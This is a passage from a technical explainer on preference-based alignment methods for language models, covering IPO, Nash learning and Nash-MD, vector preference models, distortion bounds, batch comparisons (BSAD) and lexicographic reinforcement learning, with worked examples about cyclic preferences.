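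The loss also matches the objective only if both responses in each pair come independently from μ, as the proof by Azar and colleagues assumes. If annotators never compare A with C, the loss puts A above B and B above C by the same gap. At β = 0.1, the policy then produces A 82% of the time and C 3% of the time, although annotators would pick C over A two times in three.

When the opponent is uniform, IPO scores responses by their total wins, as DPO does with equal sampling. Both can therefore fail to choose a response that beats every other.

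### A game between two policies

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) look for a policy that does well against every opponent, not just one. They first train a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts how often people pick one over the other. It makes a separate prediction for each pair, so it can represent a cycle, or Clara's 90% rate for every pair. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true rate for every pair that occurs in the data, however often each one appears. With limited data, it will be less accurate on rare pairs.

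The preference model then defines a game. Two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that annotators pick its response over the other player's:

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The goal is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent, $\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) traces the idea to voting theory of the 1960s and 1970s and also calls the policy the minimax winner or the von Neumann winner. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the same game with trajectories in place of responses.

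An equilibrium exists even when preferences form a cycle. Let v be the value of the max–min expression. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that it makes no difference which player commits first, so

$$v=\min_{\pi'}\max_\pi P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

But $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is $1 - P(\pi'\succ\pi)$, so the right-hand side is also $1 - v$. Therefore $v = 1/2$, and some policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

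In the majority cycle, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates against the three fixed answers are

$$\text{against }A:\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{c-b}{6},\qquad \text{against }B:\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{a-c}{6},\qquad \text{against }C:\ \tfrac12+\tfrac{b-a}{6}.$$

The three fractions add up to zero, so if one is positive, another must be negative and the policy loses to some fixed answer. Only the even split avoids this, because it ties with every fixed answer and therefore with every mixture of them.

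The minimax theorem needs the payoff to be an average over single responses, which reintroduces an assumption about mixtures. Zhou and colleagues score lotteries the same way, so their framework gets Ben's choices wrong. Nash learning doesn't assume transitivity, but it still treats a lottery as the average of its outcomes, so it can't represent a failure of interpolation or convexity.

Munos and colleagues also define a version in which each player pays a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, and prove that its equilibrium is unique. Suppose the reference policy gives A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. DPO trained on equally common pairs from the cycle returns the reference policy. The penalised equilibrium at β = 0.1 gives A about 14%, B 49% and C 37%, and annotators prefer its answers to the reference policy's 52% of the time.

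### Finding the equilibrium

The obvious training method is self-play, in which a policy repeatedly improves against its latest version. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can keep changing without settling. The average of all past policies may still approach the equilibrium, and *Direct Nash Optimization* reports this guarantee for an algorithm called SPO, but using the average would require a developer to store many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, an algorithm whose latest policy converges. Each round has three steps.

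1. Build an opponent by moving the current policy slightly towards the reference:
$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},$$
where η is the size of the step.

2. Find each response's win rate against this opponent, $P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)$.

3. Raise the probability of responses with high win rates:
$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}.$$

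Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference is uniform, β is 0.1 and η is 1. The opponent gives A 57% of the time and B and C 21% each. Against it, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The next policy gives A 57.3%, B 20.1% and C 22.6%, which is a little closer to the even split than the starting policy.

If the step size shrinks suitably, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound is weak when the penalty is small. At β = 0.1, it is 0.8 after 1,000 rounds, while the starting policy in the example is already only 0.14 from the even split. Raheja and Pochhi mention another algorithm, EGPO, whose latest policy also converges.

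The exact update requires going through every possible response. For language models, Munos and colleagues instead sample one response from the current policy and one from an opponent, and use the preference model to estimate the probability that the first is better. That probability minus one half, minus the penalty, serves as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent mixes the current and reference policies token by token. This is not quite the mixture in the theorem, and they leave the difference to future work.

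Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. Training against an opponent slightly closer to the reference than the current policy (a mixing weight of 0.125) gave the best results. The resulting model beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time and a self-play model 59.2% of the time. A model trained only against the fixed starting model beat that starting model 94.3% of the time but beat RLHF just 14.8% of the time, so in this test success against one fixed opponent was a poor predictor of success against others. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding from these results that their method is better than RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models and the settings were not carefully tuned.

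According to Munos and colleagues, IPO can also approximate the equilibrium that Nash learning seeks. It does so through self-play if the current policy generates the responses. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) introduced this online version.

### Scoring pairs with vectors

A network that reads both responses together has to run once for every pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a cheaper general preference model, which turns each response into a vector and computes the log-odds for a pair from the two vectors. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula. The coordinates come in k pairs, and each pair contributes

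$$s_l(y_i,y_j)=v_i^{(2l)}v_j^{(2l-1)}-v_i^{(2l-1)}v_j^{(2l)}.$$

Swapping the responses changes the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one.

With one pair of coordinates, each response is an arrow in a plane, and the score is the product of the two lengths times the sine of the angle between them. Three arrows 120 degrees apart form a cycle, because each is 120 degrees ahead of the next. If their lengths are about 0.89, every score is ln 2 and each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time. If A, B and C have arrows of equal length spaced 60 degrees apart, A and C are 120 degrees apart, and all three scores are equal because the sine of 60 degrees equals the sine of 120. With longer arrows, this spacing gives Clara's choices of A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time.

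Bradley–Terry is the special case in which every vector is (−r, 1), where r is the response's reward. The formula then reduces to the difference between the two responses' rewards. With enough coordinates, the vectors can reproduce any finite table of log-odds.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, on cyclic preferences. The vector model predicted preferences almost perfectly on pairs not seen in training, and far better than the Bradley–Terry model. This is expected, since no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a strict cycle right. The result doesn't show that ordinary preference data contain cycles worth modelling. The more flexible models that Bakshi and colleagues tried barely improved predictions of votes between chatbots.

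A preference model also needs a training method to produce a policy. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and each pair of coordinates gives a separate table of scores comparing those responses. Training then uses how well each response did against the others in every table. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* instead proposes splitting preferences explicitly into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

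### How much value can a policy lose?

A policy can win comparisons without being the most useful to people on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this gap in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses by Bradley–Terry, with log-odds equal to κ times the difference in value, so a larger κ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value of the policy it learns.

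They prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about κ/2 when κ is large, and that no method working from such comparisons can guarantee a lower one. For RLHF and DPO, the distortion is at least about κ even without a KL penalty. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially in κ or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs.

The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. If a user values two responses at a and b, then

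$$\sigma(\kappa(a-b))-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\kappa}{4}\,a-\tfrac{t}{2}\,b,\qquad t=\frac{1-e^{-\kappa}}{1+e^{-\kappa}}.$$

This holds because the logistic curve's slope is at most κ/4, and if a response is worse by d, its choice rate falls by at least td/2. Let a come from the equilibrium policy and b from the policy with the highest average value, and average over users and responses. The equilibrium policy never loses, so the left side is at least zero. The highest average value is therefore at most κ/(2t) times the equilibrium policy's, a factor of about 5 when κ is 10.

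An example with κ = 10 and a thousand responses shows why no method can do much better. One user in a hundred values one special response at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at about 0.002. The strong preference of the few users who like the special response is exactly offset by everyone else's slight preference against it, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has five times the average value of any other, but anonymous comparisons can't identify it.

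RLHF and DPO can do worse because the scores they give responses depend on which responses were compared in the data. Suppose, again with κ at 10, that half the users value A at 0.04 and B and C at 0, while the other half value A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1. A random user picks A over C 30% of the time and B over C 25% of the time. If almost all the comparisons involve C, both methods score A above B. If the developer then has to withdraw C and the penalty is small, the chatbot almost always gives A, which has an average value of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for B. The equilibrium is to give B, because users prefer it to A 70% of the time.

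The comparison makes Nash learning look slightly better than it is. Nash learning needs the true rate at which B is preferred to A, and a preference model trained on very few such comparisons may get that rate wrong.

### What the equilibrium leaves out

Munos and colleagues argue that their solution reflects the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF and changes more smoothly when the population changes. Both claims hold in their example, where preferences are close to a perfect cycle, but they can fail elsewhere. For example, if 51% of annotators prefer one answer and 49% another, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives the majority's answer.

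In the majority cycle, the equilibrium changes as follows when the share of annotators with the ranking A, B, C grows and the other two groups stay equal in size.

| Share who rank A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 49% | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When 49% of annotators favour A, B and C are each the favourite of about a quarter, yet the equilibrium gives C 49% and B 2%. A further shift of two percentage points towards A removes C, because A then beats both rivals. RLHF with equal sampling and a small penalty would give A in all of the last three rows, so the equilibrium includes more groups' favourites in the middle two. But its percentages are set to avoid losing comparisons and aren't proportional to the groups' sizes.

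A KL penalty softens the jump, because the penalised equilibrium is unique and changes gradually. It doesn't make the shares proportional, so a developer who wants proportional answers needs a different objective.

The equilibrium also doesn't reflect how strongly people care, beyond what their choice rates reveal. If a majority mildly prefers one answer and a minority strongly prefers another, the equilibrium may give only the majority's answer, even when the minority's has the higher average value. According to the distortion bounds, every method has this problem if it uses only anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues avoid it by using information about who made each judgement.

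Nash learning and RLHF can disagree even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, and the policy must give the first exactly twice as often as the second. RLHF chooses a mix of the first two, which has an expected reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Nash learning chooses the third, because annotators prefer it to the mix 50.5% of the time. The methods differ because the second response's high reward counts for more in an average of rewards than in a tally of comparisons.

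### Comparing batches of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from preferences began with control tasks, where an agent takes a series of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents BSAD, an algorithm for such tasks that never estimates a reward.

BSAD works backwards from the last step. In each state it picks two actions to compare and tries each several times, following the best policy found so far for the remaining steps. A person then sees both batches of results and says which is better on average. The algorithm repeats these comparisons until one action has beaten every alternative with enough statistical confidence, then moves back a step. While working on one step, it uses the earlier steps to explore, so that it reaches every state often enough.

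The batches are necessary because single comparisons can favour the wrong action. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0.9 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. The risky action has a higher average reward, 1.81, but loses nine single comparisons out of ten. In batches of ten, the risky action wins about 65% of the time, since one large reward is enough to put the batch ahead.

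BSAD does not use a reward model, but Zhang and colleagues still assume that each trajectory has an expected reward, that people judge a batch correctly by its average, and that a single deterministic policy is best in every state. The number of trials the algorithm needs also grows with the number of states. In a language model, every unfinished response is a state, so the algorithm would be impractical.

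Still, the comparison people make in this method is closer to the one in the existence theorem than the comparison they make in DPO. Colaço Carr and colleagues build a best policy backwards by comparing trajectory distributions, and a batch is a sample from a distribution. If people's rankings of large batches were total, transitive and consistent, the same backwards search could in principle find the best policy without an underlying reward. Ben could reject a policy after seeing a poisonous recipe in its batch. But a batch of a hundred would almost always miss a one-in-a-million risk, so this would not enforce his ban on all risk.

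### Rewards in order of priority

Erin wants correct answers first and polite ones second, which violates interpolation. More comparisons of the usual kind won't help, and neither will a game between policies. She needs a method that keeps her two goals separate. Lexicographic reinforcement learning does this with a list of rewards, as Hausner's theorem suggests.

A simple version estimates the expected total of the highest-priority reward for each action. It discards every action with an estimate below the highest, then uses the next reward to choose among those left. In the fabric example, it chooses curt advice for wool and polite advice for cotton, where both kinds always work.

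Estimates from data rarely tie exactly. If the estimated chances of success on cotton are 99.98% and 100.01%, noise in the third or fourth digit determines the choice, and politeness never matters. One remedy is to treat small differences as ties. Shakerinava and colleagues cite an algorithm by Wray and others that converges if each objective is allowed some slack. But an agent allowed to give up one percentage point of correctness at each of ten steps could lose up to ten points overall, which Erin would not accept.

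Shakerinava and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Skalse and others, which offers methods based on action values and policy gradients, with proofs of convergence. Such algorithms usually discount each reward separately. The Safety First goal's rule for single steps also weights each reward by the chance that the rest of the interaction stays safe. An algorithm that allows only separate discounts would value rewards as if the interaction always ended safely.

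Lexicographic methods still need someone to supply the list of rewards. Developers could ask annotators separately which answer is more correct and which is more polite, and fit a reward to each set of judgements. But if the majority judgements about politeness formed a cycle, no politeness reward could represent them. Lexicographic methods also can't represent goals like Ben's that violate convexity, because preferences based on a list of expected rewards always satisfy it.

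| Method | What it assumes | What it handles | What it does not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | A suitable fixed opponent, with both responses in each pair drawn independently from it | Choice rates without a score-difference form, and pairs that always go one way | Attitudes to risk; in a cycle, the result depends on the opponent |
| Nash learning | Accurate choice rates for all relevant pairs, and gambles judged by averaging over responses | Majority cycles | Failed interpolation or convexity, and strength of preference |
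| General preference model | Log-odds that follow from one vector per response | Predicting cyclic choices | Attitudes to risk; it also needs a separate method to train a policy |
| BSAD | A hidden trajectory reward, correct judgements of batches and few states | Errors from fitting a reward model, and single comparisons that mislead about averages | Cycles, and goals that no reward expresses |
| Lexicographic reinforcement learning | A known list of rewards in order of priority | Failed interpolation | Failed convexity, and cycles within any one priority |
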